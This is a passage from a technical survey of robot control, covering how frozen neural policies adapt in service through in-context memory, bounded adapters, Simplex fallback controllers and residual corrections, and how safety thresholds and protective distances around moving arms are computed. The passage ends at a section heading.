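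A small network can have a long memory. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained one network with 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. Its memory is 16 numbers, which the software resets whenever it activates the policy. The network flew ten real drones weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. On one of them, its tracking error was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy trained for that drone alone. The researchers could also recover a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers with a linear formula, so this memory is easier to inspect than RMA's code.

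The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes a similar approach in *RopeFormer* (2026), where a frozen policy uses the record of earlier attempts to handle unfamiliar ropes. The record can also come from another task. In *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026), an arm's policy receives three recorded movements that show how the arm responds to commands under its current controller. In one comparison, this raised the policy's score from 0.15 to 0.47. Such a recording needs the same protection as a weight, because a robot that replaces it with its own data and saves the new version for later use has stored something it learned in service.

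A person can also supply the description of the robot's damage. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026), a frozen model given a written description predicted a robot's motion better than models fine-tuned on ten minutes of new data. The test measured only prediction, and a wrong description could presumably mislead the model.

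### Fitting a few numbers around a frozen policy

Some systems keep the policy frozen but fit a small model of how the robot responds. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares each movement with the command that would have produced it on an unchanged robot. It considers three explanations for each axis of motion: nothing has changed, the robot scales and shifts every command, or the response depends on the robot's state, as when it picks up a load. It weights the explanations by how well they have predicted recent movements, then picks the command with the smallest expected error.

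Suppose the software gives 80% weight to a robot that moves half as far as commanded, and 20% to an unchanged robot. Ignoring the uncertainty within each explanation, it multiplies the next command by

(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0.5²) = 1.5.

If it were certain that the robot moved half as far, it would multiply by 2.

Average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9% across five policies and eleven simulated changes, such as weak joints, late commands and hidden loads. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt seven other methods for comparison. *Robots that learn to adapt* (Nagabandi and Clavera, 2019) describes one of them, GrBAL, which updates the weights of a motion model at every time step, always starting from the same pretrained weights. The results below are for one of the five policies.

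| Method | What changes in service | Success after a physical change | Success with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Nothing | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| RMA-style | Inferred code | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| GrBAL | Weights of a motion model | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | Fitted response to commands | 69.6% | 95.0% |

The success rate when nothing has changed matters a lot, because most robots work normally most of the time. GrBAL lost almost 14 points in that condition. The RMA-style method lost five even with all its weights frozen, so a wrong inference can make a healthy robot perform worse. The comparison somewhat favours RoboAda, since none of the other methods was designed for policies that issue commands in batches. RoboAda has no stability guarantee and has been tested only in simulation. It is a form of online learning on a very small scale, although it starts afresh in each episode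 and makes no permanent changes.

### Telemetry-Aware Action Rectification

A robot can infer its condition only after it has moved. Many joint motors already report their temperature, current and voltage, which Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, use to correct commands directly. Their method, Telemetry-Aware Action Rectification (TeAR), places a small network between a frozen policy and the low-level controller. The network receives the policy's command, the robot's state and the three readings for each joint. For each component a of the command, on a scale from −1 to 1, the corrected value is

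a′ = clip(γa + δ, −1, 1), with γ = 1 + 0.75 g tanh u and δ = 0.30 g tanh v.

Here u and v are the network's outputs, and tanh keeps their effect between −1 and 1. The gate g is a fixed formula that controls how much correction the network can make. Each of the three readings has a severity z from 0 to 1. For temperature, z rises from 0 at 42 °C to 1 at 55 °C. The gate is the sum of 3z² − 2z³ over the three readings, capped at 1.

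When all readings are normal, g is zero and the command passes through unchanged, whatever the network's weights. Tests of the original policy under normal readings therefore remain valid after engineers add TeAR. Sagar and Senanayake confirmed this in 60 simulated episodes, in which the arm followed exactly the same path with and without the correction. The guarantee depends on working sensors, though. A thermometer stuck at 30 °C would hide real heating, and one stuck at 60 °C would open the gate on a cool arm.

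Suppose the policy's command is 0.4 and the temperature is 48.5 °C, with normal current and voltage. Then g is 0.5, the gain lies between 0.625 and 1.375, and the offset lies between −0.15 and 0.15. The corrected command can be anything from 0.10 to 0.70. At 55 °C or above, the range widens to between −0.20 and 1.00, so the network could reverse the movement or turn it into the largest one allowed. It could also change a command of zero to 0.30, moving an arm that the policy had commanded to stay still. The bounds limit how far TeAR can change a command, but they do not keep the arm away from a person.

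The network learned its corrections from recorded demonstrations combined with invented readings. In the training model, a joint carries out the full command up to 43 °C. Above that, the fraction it carries out falls linearly, reaching 5% at 75 °C. The network's target was the demonstrated command divided by that fraction, kept within the command limits. At 59 °C the fraction is 0.525, so a command of 0.4 becomes 0.76. Sagar and Senanayake did not fit these curves to any particular motor.

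The simulation tests covered 18 policy–task pairs under seven kinds of stress. Every pair's average success rate across the seven rose, by 4.3 to 44.8 percentage points, but some results under individual stresses got worse. Under low voltage, for example, one policy's success rate at stacking blocks fell from 11% to 1%.

In a separate test on four pairs, the simulated motors responded differently from the training model. TeAR succeeded in 31.8% of episodes and the frozen policy in 25.6%. A simple inverse, which divides each command by the fraction that the training model predicts, reached 30.6%. TeAR's advantage is inconclusive over both the frozen policy (95% interval −0.1 to 11.2 points) and the inverse (−3.3 to 6.1). TeAR improved the average for all four pairs, whereas the inverse made two of them worse. But an average gain of 1.2 points is a weak reason to use a neural network instead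 of an inverse that an engineer can check by hand.

The physical test used a low-cost arm that had to lift a cube. With a hot shoulder, the arm succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with TeAR and 15 of 20 without it. With both shoulder and wrist hot, it succeeded in 17 with TeAR and 14 without it. The reported gains of 10 and 15 percentage points therefore amount to five extra lifts in 40 attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

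### Could the correction overheat a motor or hide wear?

TeAR learns to send larger commands to hot joints, and the heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of its torque. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured this on a four-legged robot. For its hip and thigh motors, the heat in watts is

P = 0.494 τ² (1 + 0.0039 (T − 25)),

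where τ is the torque in N·m and T the temperature in °C. The last factor accounts for the rising resistance of hot copper. At 75 °C, a torque of 6 N·m produces about 21 W of heat and 9 N·m produces about 48 W.

Short trials would not reveal the danger of overheating. An extra 10 W warms such a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but it raises the motor's eventual steady temperature by roughly 20 °C. The extra 27 W in this example would hardly warm the motor during a single lift, but it could overheat the motor if the work continued.

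If a hot joint really does move less than commanded, TeAR's larger command may only restore the torque that a cool joint would have produced. Even then, the motor carries more load than it would have if the weaker movement had been left uncorrected. The published tests measure task success, so they do not settle whether the larger commands add heat. In the test with altered motor responses, the simulated readings also stayed fixed throughout each episode, so no command could heat a motor.

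A robot can instead move in a way that reduces the strain on its motors. Ségas and colleagues trained a walking policy in simulation, penalising it for the temperatures that the robot's hottest motors would eventually reach. The policy has no temperature input. The real robot walked with a 5 kg load for 174 minutes until its battery ran out, whereas a robot with an ordinary policy overheated after 19 minutes. The policy in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) also protects the motors, but it makes the robot walk conservatively even when they are cool. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) addresses this with a second pretrained network that adjusts commands according to the motors' thermal state. It aims to allow full performance when the motors are cool and to protect them when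 they are hot.

Compensation can also hide wear, as it can with calibration offsets. If a worn gearbox makes a motor draw more current, TeAR's gate may open and the arm may still get the box to the bench. Makers could log when the gate opens and how large each correction is. If the gate opens on a cool, empty arm at the start of a shift, that would be a good reason to call a technician.

### What can the makers test before release?

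With frozen weights, the same inputs and memory produce the same command, unless the policy is designed to add randomness. Engineers can therefore replay a recorded incident and reproduce the robot's behaviour.

Engineers cannot test every input, because RMA's adaptation module alone receives 2,100 numbers, 42 for each of 50 time steps. Testing the policy on the eight-number code would be more practical. If the software confined each of the eight numbers to a fixed range, engineers could simulate every combination of five values per number, or 390,625 combinations. At one minute per combination and 1,000 simulations at a time, this would take about six and a half hours. NASA similarly tested its rocket controller with the adaptive gain held at each limit.

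Such a test could miss a failure between the chosen values. It would also miss failures that occur only while the code is changing. The code and the robot's motion depend on each other, so the two can oscillate even with frozen weights. A longer memory makes testing harder. A false reading drops out of RMA's history after half a second, but it could affect LocoFormer for up to 18 seconds and RAPTOR until the next reset.

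Outside the training range, there are encouraging examples but no guarantees.

| System | Condition | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | 12 kg payload | Up to 6 kg | Usually walked |
| LocoFormer | Lower legs removed | Complete legs | Walked after 7–8 seconds |
| RAPTOR | Thrust 12 times the weight | Up to 5 times | Stable in simulation, but with a large height error |
| RAPTOR | Velocity readings 10–30 ms late | No such delay | Height oscillated in simulation |

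The late readings caused trouble because RAPTOR estimates a drone's dynamics largely from changes in its velocity. Eschmann and colleagues had varied the drones' weight, size and motors in training, but not their sensor delay.

A robot should slow down or stop in an unfamiliar condition, so it needs a way to detect one. Zhang and colleagues compared a policy's predictions of its camera's view with what the camera then recorded. A robot with weak actuators or long delays showed a larger mismatch than a normal robot in at least 97% of comparisons. For hidden payloads, which have no effect until the robot grasps the object, the figure was only about 80%.

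## How can learning in service be confined to a bounded adapter?

A robot's makers can keep the tested policy frozen and confine all learning to an adapter, a small separate component that corrects the policy's commands. Fixed software outside the adapter limits the size of each correction. The robot can compensate for changes that its training did not cover. Even if the learning goes wrong, every command stays within a known distance of the frozen policy's command. But the limit applies to one command at a time, so small errors in the same direction can still add up.

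Suppose the warehouse robot's policy commands the shoulder to turn at 0.30 radians per second, but a stiff gearbox delivers only 90% of any commanded speed. An adapter with an authority limit of 0.05 radians per second can learn to add 0.033 to the command, which restores the intended speed. If a faulty sensor later raises the learned correction to 2 radians per second, the robot still adds only 0.05.

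### Properties that engineers can test

An adapter counts as sandboxed here if it has six properties, each of which engineers can test before release.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The base policy is frozen | Its weights, scaling and control rate are identical before and after a day of adaptation |
| The adapter starts as a no-op | With a new adapter installed, replay produces exactly the original commands |
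| It has an authority limit | Test software sends huge, random and alternating corrections, and the final command never moves further than the limit |
| It cannot write to safety thresholds or logs | The operating system refuses every attempt |
| What it learns expires | The correction returns to zero after each job and after a power cut |
| Operators can remove it during operation | The robot continues or stops safely when they switch the adapter off at random moments |

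Engineers can test the authority limit by replacing the adapter's output with the worst corrections they can devise and running the whole robot with them. This test does not depend on what the adapter has learned, so if the robot passes, they do not have to repeat it after every update.

A correction that reverses direction in time with the arm's natural swing may shake the arm harder than one that stays at the limit. To find the worst corrections, engineers should therefore also test variations between the limits, as NASA did with its rocket's adaptive gain.

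Expiry controls how long a bad correction lasts. Leakage and projection can keep a learned value small, but only a reset removes it. If the adapter resets after every delivery, a correction learned from a jammed gripper cannot affect the next one.

### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

Much of this isolation dates from the 1990s, when engineers wanted to replace factory control software without stopping the machines. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a design for this called Simplex. Critical systems at the time often ran identical software on several computers and used the majority's output. An upgrade therefore had no effect until it reached a majority of the computers, and then a single bug could bring the system down. Simplex allows the outputs to differ and accepts new software as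 long as the machine stays within safe operating conditions.

New software first runs on live inputs, with its output sent to a monitor instead of the motors. Once the output has settled, the system switches to the new software, and it can switch back automatically if the new software fails. A separate safety unit handles all communication for the untrusted software. This unit can also have higher priority on the processor, so a runaway calculation cannot delay it. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members changed the control software and inserted bugs of their choice. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

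*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual modern form, which has a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller that typically stops the machine, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the two controllers need not do the same job. The warehouse robot's safe controller would have to brake in time but would not have to deliver boxes.

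The monitor must switch to the safe controller early enough for it to prevent harm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calculates the switching distance for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a braking deceleration of 1.6 m/s². From full speed, the rover needs v²/2a = 0.2 m to stop. With a safety margin of 0.2 m and 1 cm for gaps between the sensors, the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 m away. Every tenth of a second, the monitor simulates one step of the proposed command. If that step would leave too little room to stop, the safe controller takes over. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

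### Retraining the untrusted controller

In the original Simplex, a controller that had failed stayed off until somebody re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the failed controller, a neural network, but only while the safe controller is driving, so the network never drives while its weights are changing. During retraining, the network still outputs commands, a simulation computes what each would have done, and training penalises those that would have left too little room to stop.

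In 10,000 runs, the safe controller took over 456 times, which allowed about 71,000 updates. When Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions, it proposed an unsafe command in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. After the first 20,000 updates, however, the average return was slightly worse than at the start, so a robot that resumed work then would have had a safer but somewhat less effective controller.

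Their experiments with a simulated pendulum also show that when a monitor overrides a command, the software should record the rejected command for training, as well as the one the robot carried out. Controllers trained only on the safe replacement commands proposed an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained on their own rejected commands, with a penalty, proposed none.

The safety guarantee assumes full knowledge of the rover's state and a correct model of its motion. If worn tyres reduced the braking deceleration to 1.2 m/s², the rover would need 0.27 m to stop from full speed, using up 7 cm of the safety margin. The obstacles also stayed in the same places during training and testing.

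*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the scheme by using checks while the system runs instead of an advance proof that the safe controller works. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) extends it by having a verified, physics-based controller correct unsafe learning on the real machine as well as take over when necessary.

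None of these designs keeps the learned controller close to a tested one. As long as the rover has room to stop, a retrained network can drive it anywhere. Simplex could prevent a collision but would not stop the warehouse robot from taking every box to the wrong bench.

### Neural-Fly: twelve adjustable numbers

A system can also limit what there is to learn. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, let a drone adjust just 12 numbers in flight. They approximate the unmodelled force of the air on the drone as

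f ≈ φ(x) a,

where x is the drone's state, φ is a neural network that outputs a set of features, and a holds the 12 coefficients that combine them. The researchers trained φ offline on 12 minutes of flight in six steady wind conditions. During training, a second network tried to identify the wind condition from the features, and φ learned to make this difficult. Information about the current wind therefore ended up mainly in the coefficients.

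In flight, φ stays frozen and the coefficients change according to

dâ/dt = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s.

Here â is the current estimate of a, y is the measured air force, s is the tracking error, R represents noise, and P controls how fast each coefficient adapts. The −λâ term is leakage. The middle term reduces the error in the predicted force, and the last term reduces the tracking error. For example, if there were only one feature, with a value of 2 N and a coefficient of 1, the predicted force would be 2 N. If the measured force were 3 N, the middle term would move the coefficient towards 1.5.

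O'Connell and colleagues compared several controllers on a figure-of-eight course in a wind tunnel, at wind speeds up to about twice the highest in the training data.

| Mean tracking error | No wind | Steady wind, 12.1 m/s | Wind varying around 8.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional nonlinear controller | 10.8 cm | 21.6 cm | 28.2 cm |
| Same adaptation law, no learned features | 5.0 cm | 11.2 cm | 12.1 cm |
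| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 cm | 9.4 cm | 8.0 cm |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 cm | 8.7 cm | 6.9 cm |

Adaptation without learned features halved the conventional controller's error, which was most of the improvement. The learned features helped most in varying wind, and they still worked fairly well when trained on data from a lighter drone of a different shape.

Twelve coefficients are few enough to test at their limits. If each had a fixed minimum and maximum, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of extremes. Because the predicted force is linear in the coefficients, the largest correction for any given motion would occur at one of those combinations. The published adaptation law uses leakage but sets no such limits. Even if it did, tests at the extremes would not prove stability while the coefficients are changing.

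Neural-Fly does have a stability theorem. It states that the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value of

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖).

The first term depends on d, the part of the aerodynamic force that the features cannot represent. The second term depends on the measurement noise ε, and the last depends on the leakage and how fast the wind changes. The constants depend on the features and the controller's settings. Even with perfect features, perfect sensors and steady wind, the leakage keeps the bound above zero.

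The theorem does not require persistent excitation, so the drone does not have to make extra movements to stay stable. It assumes that the desired path has bounded derivatives, that noise is bounded, and that the drone moves according to the stated equations. In those equations, the commanded force acts without delay and thrust has no limit. On the real drone, computation and communication took 15 to 30 milliseconds, and O'Connell and colleagues say that behaviour near the limits of the motors needs more research. The guarantee therefore does not cover a drone already at full thrust in a gust, when accurate control may matter most.

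### Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation

Neural-Fly corrects a conventional controller, for which engineers can write down the equations. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, add a residual to a frozen neural policy. The final command is

a = π(s) + u, with ‖u‖ ≤ ε and |uⱼ| ≤ εⱼ,

where π(s) is the base policy's command and u is the residual. One limit applies to the residual as a whole and another to each joint j. The residual is a weighted sum of 2,500 fixed features, and only the weights of that sum change in service. One set of weights changes quickly to handle sudden effects, while a slower set retains lasting corrections. Both have leakage.

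Before the residual r reaches the joints, the software adjusts its size:

uⱼ = ρⱼ γ βⱼ rⱼ.

The directional gate ρⱼ is 1 if the residual has the same sign as the base command. If the signs differ, ρⱼ is a smaller number κ, because the residual might cancel a movement that keeps the robot upright. The overall gain γ depends on performance:

γ = γ_min + k (J* − J)/(J* − J_min).

J* is the normal performance score, J is the recent score, and J_min is the lowest score since the trouble began. The software keeps γ between zero and a fixed maximum. The multiplier βⱼ increases for a joint whose error stays large.

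Suppose a gearbox fault reduced the score from its normal 100 to 60, and the score has since recovered to 80. With γ_min = 0.2 and k = 0.8, γ is 0.6. The base policy commands 0.30 radians per second, the learner proposes adding 0.05, and β is 1.2, so the residual is 0.036 and the final command is 0.336. If the learner had proposed −0.05 and κ were 0.25, the residual would be −0.009 and the final command 0.291.

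These rules suit a walking robot better than an arm near people. If a person blocks the arm, performance drops and γ rises, so the residual gains influence when it should have less. The gate also lets the full residual through when the base command is exactly zero, which for a speed-controlled joint means "stay still". The published equation only increases β, up to a cap. An arm would need extra rules that set the residual to zero during a stop or unexpected contact and reset β after each job.

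Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the gate never enlarges the residual or the part of it that opposes the base policy, but they state that this is "not a stability theorem". The gate helps only if the base policy's commands still steady the robot after the change. If a fault makes those commands harmful, the gate weakens the residual that would counteract them.

### What the residual achieved

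Most of the tests used a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot. Partway through each run, the researchers increased the friction or the robot's mass, or weakened its motors. The table gives average total returns over 30 runs, where higher is better.

| Method | Friction × 2.1 | Mass × 1.15 | Motor strength × 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 17,233 | 18,411 | 9,562 |
| Online weight updates | 9,470 | 14,432 | 8,651 |
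| Frozen policy with bounded residual | 18,783 | 20,150 | 13,520 |
| RMA | 20,246 | 21,923 | 15,208 |
| OSI | 21,895 | 22,289 | 13,458 |
| PEARL | 17,593 | 19,282 | 18,260 |

After the friction change, the bounded residual improved the frozen policy's return by 9%, while updating all the weights reduced it by 45%. Results also varied much more with the weight updates, with a standard deviation of 2,450 compared with 143 for the residual.

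RMA, OSI and PEARL all infer the current condition from recent experience, and their weights were frozen in these tests. RMA had a higher return than the residual in all three conditions, and PEARL had by far the highest return with weak motors. These methods had trained on varied dynamics, whereas the residual's base policy had trained only on a normal robot. The returns also partly reflect how well each policy walked before the change. Even so, makers who can anticipate a change may do better to train for it. The residual is more useful when they cannot, or when they do not want to retrain a policy that has already passed its tests.

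Jayasinghe and colleagues emphasise recovery time, the number of steps needed to regain half of the lost reward. After the friction change, the residual took 189 steps, while OSI had not recovered after 4,500. But OSI still earned about 97% of its earlier reward, so it had little to regain.

The limits also improved the learning. Without them, the residual never recovered from the friction change with 1,000, 2,500 or 10,000 features. With 2,500 features, adding the size limits brought the recovery time to 3,834 steps, adding the directional gate reduced it to 448, and adding the two gain rules reduced it to 189. With 10,000 features, the complete version took 339 steps. In the most severe motor fault, the robot failed with or without the residual.

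The test on a real ViperX arm is less conclusive. When the researchers reduced the arm's response to commands, the residual shortened the average recovery from 498 to 401 steps, or 19.5%. Each average covers ten trials, and the standard deviations were 244 and 186 steps. If the trials were independent, the difference is about as large as its standard error, so chance could explain it. With a dead zone in the motors, the improvement was only 5%.

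### Reshaping commands and switching adapters off

An adapter can reshape the frozen policy's commands instead of adding a correction to them. *Warp* (Hirschowitz and Ramos, 2026) passes each command through an adjustable curve. The curve starts as a straight line that leaves commands unchanged. It always rises, so a larger command stays larger, and it keeps the result within the permitted range. But it does not limit how far a command can move within that range. On a scale from −1 to 1, it could turn 0.1 into 0.9, so Warp would need a separate authority limit.

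Hirschowitz and Ramos trained Warp and an ordinary residual for 50 attempts each on a low-cost arm that inserts a peg with 2 mm of clearance. In 20 test attempts, the frozen policy succeeded nine times, the residual 13 times and Warp 14 times. Warp's successful insertions took a median of 3.25 seconds, compared with 4.65 for the residual. In simulation, Warp was best on all four tasks with one optimiser but not with another, so its advantage depended on the training method. Hirschowitz and Ramos do not report switching Warp off during a run.

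Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, tested switching an adapter off during operation. The adapter helps a frozen humanoid policy cross stairs and gaps by adding corrections to the target positions of the robot's lower-body joints. A fixed mask prevents it from changing the upper-body targets. An operator or other software switches the adapter on or off through a gate that the adapter cannot control. In simulation, the robot kept walking on flat ground when the researchers switched the adapter off, and the corrections resumed smoothly when they switched it on again.

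Switching off the adapter is safe only where the base policy can control the robot alone. Doing so halfway up a staircase would be unsafe, because the frozen policy alone failed all ten attempts at the hard upward stairs. The software may therefore have to wait for flat ground or bring the robot to a stable stop first. GRAFT also learns entirely in simulation and does not change in service, so it is a good example of isolation but not of online learning.

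A correction can also be made inside the policy network. *Escaping the Diversity Trap in Robotic Manipulation via Anchor-Centric Adaptation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of weights that start at zero, so the policy initially behaves as before. But limiting those weights would not directly limit movement. Li and colleagues found that adapting weights inside their humanoid policy worked almost as well on hard terrain as correcting its output, with 35 successes out of 40 compared with 39. On flat ground, where no correction was necessary, adapting the weights changed the commands about 13 times as much as correcting the output did. The version of GRAFT that used the robot's own depth camera also disturbed flat-ground walking, nearly nine times as much as the version with perfect terrain data.

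*Robo-ValueRL* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains the gate along with the residual correction. The correction has a fixed maximum size, and the gate multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. Training also penalizes departures from the base policy on old demonstrations. After three rounds of 500 attempts each, success at inserting a computer chip rose from 46% to 86%. The gate stayed closed most of the time and opened during difficult steps, such as the insertion itself. A learned gate like this can reduce unnecessary corrections, but it cannot replace an off switch, because the next round of training might open it at the wrong time. Even then, the correction could not exceed its fixed maximum.

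### How small corrections add up

An authority limit on speed does not limit how far a joint moves. Suppose the warehouse robot's adapter adds its maximum of 0.05 radians per second to the shoulder for 2 seconds, which is 20 commands at ten commands a second. If nothing corrects the movement, the joint turns an extra 0.1 radians, and the robot's hand, 0.8 m from the shoulder, moves an extra 8 cm. That could push a box off the edge of a shelf or trap a person's fingers against it.

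The base policy may detect the error through its camera and correct it. However, some policies issue commands in batches and use no new camera images until the batch ends, and others may not react to an error absent from their training.

The effect of a limit also depends on what the adapter corrects. A limit of 0.05 radians on a joint's target position keeps the hand within about 4 cm of its intended place, however long the correction lasts. But if the whole correction is applied within a tenth of a second, the hand moves at up to 0.4 m/s, so a position correction needs a speed limit as well. A torque limit alone constrains neither position nor speed, because even a small constant torque keeps accelerating the joint if nothing resists it.

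The accumulated effect therefore needs its own limit. Capping the sum of the corrections is simple but can block useful ones. With a cap of 0.025 radians, or 2 cm at the hand, the adapter that compensates for the stiff gearbox would have to stop after 0.75 seconds, even though it is keeping the arm on course.

A better check compares the joint's measured movement with the movement the base policy commanded. Over 2 seconds at 0.30 radians per second, the shoulder should turn 0.60 radians. With the stiff gearbox, it turns 0.54 radians without the adapter and 0.60 with it, so the useful correction passes. On a healthy arm, an unnecessary correction of 0.05 radians per second would bring the total to 0.70 radians if left running, but the check would stop the adapter after half a second, when the difference reached 0.025 radians. The measurement must come from a sensor the adapter does not learn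 from.

Small movements allowed at each joint can also add up at the hand. Suppose an arm is straight, with the shoulder 0.8 m from the hand and the elbow 0.4 m from it. If both joints turn an extra 0.05 radians per second in the same direction, the hand can drift 12 cm in 2 seconds. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the hand's movement as well as each joint's.

Finally, the safety monitor must check the command after the adapter has corrected it. If the policy commands 0.98 m/s near people and the adapter adds 0.05 m/s, the robot exceeds its 1.0 m/s speed limit even though the policy and the adapter each stayed within their own limits.

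## Must safety thresholds stay frozen?

A robot should not be able to loosen its own safety thresholds in service. But freezing them is not enough, because a safety monitor compares each threshold with measured or learned values, and errors in those values can weaken protection as much as a wrong threshold. A threshold that was right at release can also become wrong as brakes wear or loads change. Researchers have built systems that recompute safe limits while a robot works, but their safety guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail in a busy warehouse.

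### Why a learning robot should not set its own limits

A safety threshold is a standard for judging the rest of the robot, including the parts that learn. If learning can change the threshold, the robot can pass a check it used to fail without behaving any better. Suppose a robot's policy makes it drive at 1.1 m/s near people, where the limit is 1.0 m/s. A policy update that slows the robot enough would make it comply, but so would an update that raises the limit to 1.2 m/s.

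Ordinary performance data would favour loosening a safety threshold. Suppose a fixed arm at the packing bench stops whenever a person comes within its protective distance. It stops 40 times a shift with a wide distance and 25 times with a narrower one. If each stop lasts 20 seconds, the narrower distance saves five minutes a shift. Software that learns from the number of boxes packed would record that gain every day, but its data might never include the injury that the wider distance prevents.

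A long period without incidents can also make a safety margin seem too wide. Suppose that, on average, somebody walks quickly towards the arm just as it moves at full speed once in 10,000 working hours. There is about a 90% chance that this won't happen in the first 1,000 hours. A separation distance too short to prevent the injury would therefore probably seem adequate for three months of two-shift work.

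When a safeguard stops the arm for a person, nobody finds out whether the arm would have hit them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give an example of 500 recorded episodes with no known harm, 12 of which ended because an operator or a backup controller stepped in. Without the interventions, the share of harmful episodes could have been anything from 0 to 2.4%. If all 12 count as harmful, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3.9% at 95% confidence. A learning rule therefore has no basis for counting all 12 as safe.

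Thresholds need different levels of protection. Yang and colleagues separate limits that follow from a safety analysis, such as a protective distance, from warning levels that engineers can set only by experience, such as how many human interventions a week should prompt an investigation. Engineers may need to revise a warning level once they know the site. Keeping the two kinds apart helps stop people from relaxing a safety limit just to silence an alarm.

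### The protective distance around a moving arm

The protective distance must leave enough room for the robot to stop before a walking person reaches it. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, now contains the formulas for this distance in a binding annex. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the 2025 edition took them over from a separate technical specification. Yang and colleagues use the following form, which assumes constant braking:

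S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + v_r²/(2a) + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the robot's reaction time, and T_s the time it then needs to stop. The braking deceleration a equals v_r/T_s. C is the distance a hand or body can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4. The table gives the distance for this case and two variations.

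| Part of the distance | As tested | With learned values | With hot brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the arm reacts and stops | 0.80 m | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Arm's travel while reacting | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.15 m | 0.25 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Uncertainty in the person's position | 0.10 m | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
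| Uncertainty in the arm's position | 0.02 m | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| **Protective distance** | **1.42 m** | **1.14 m** | **1.63 m** |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the tested distance. The 1.2 metres stored in the warehouse robot covers only the robot's own travel, which is enough if everyone nearby stands still. With a heavy load, the robot takes almost 1.9 seconds to react and stop from 1.0 m/s. If a person may be walking towards it, the formula requires about 4 metres before any allowances, so a loaded robot would have to drive much more slowly in a shared aisle.

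### How learned inputs can loosen a frozen rule

In the middle column of the table, the formula is frozen but its inputs can adapt. Suppose the software learns a stopping time of 0.3 seconds by averaging recent stops, most of them made with a cool, empty arm. Suppose also that a noise estimator cuts the position uncertainty from 10 to 3 cm after a morning in which the sensor faced only a plain wall. The formula is unchanged, but the protective distance falls by 28 cm.

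Suppose the brakes are hot and need 0.5 seconds. The person and the arm together cover 1.31 metres before the arm stops, so a person who was 1.14 metres away when the arm began to react would reach it while it was still moving. The original 1.42 metres would have prevented contact, but with 11 cm to spare instead of the intended 32 cm.

A calibration offset can have the same effect. If a faulty correction adds 10 cm to every measured distance, a person measured at 1.42 metres is really 1.32 metres away. The average stopping time is also the wrong figure to use, even when the software measures it correctly, because half of all stops may take longer.

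Yang and colleagues recommend comparing in-service measurements with ranges engineers have validated, rather than putting them straight into the formula as exact values. For the arm, the makers could give the safety monitor its own frozen figures of 0.4 seconds and 10 cm. The motion planner could still use the learned stopping time to plan smoother movements, as long as the monitor did not use it.

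A policy update can invalidate a threshold too. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a light curtain that guards the open side of a humanoid's workspace. The robot's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. The curtain's distance is S = K T + C, where T is the stopping time, K is 1.6 m/s for a walking person, and C is 128 mm if the curtain can detect objects 30 mm wide. A robot that stops in 0.5 seconds needs the curtain about 0.93 metres away, but if a new balancing policy lengthens the stop to 0.8 seconds, the distance rises to 1.41 metres. Engineers can only bound the stopping time by measuring the worst stops, so they would have to repeat the measurements after every change to the balancing policy. The humanoid can also walk towards the curtain, so the design restricts its route and speed.

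### When a fixed limit becomes wrong

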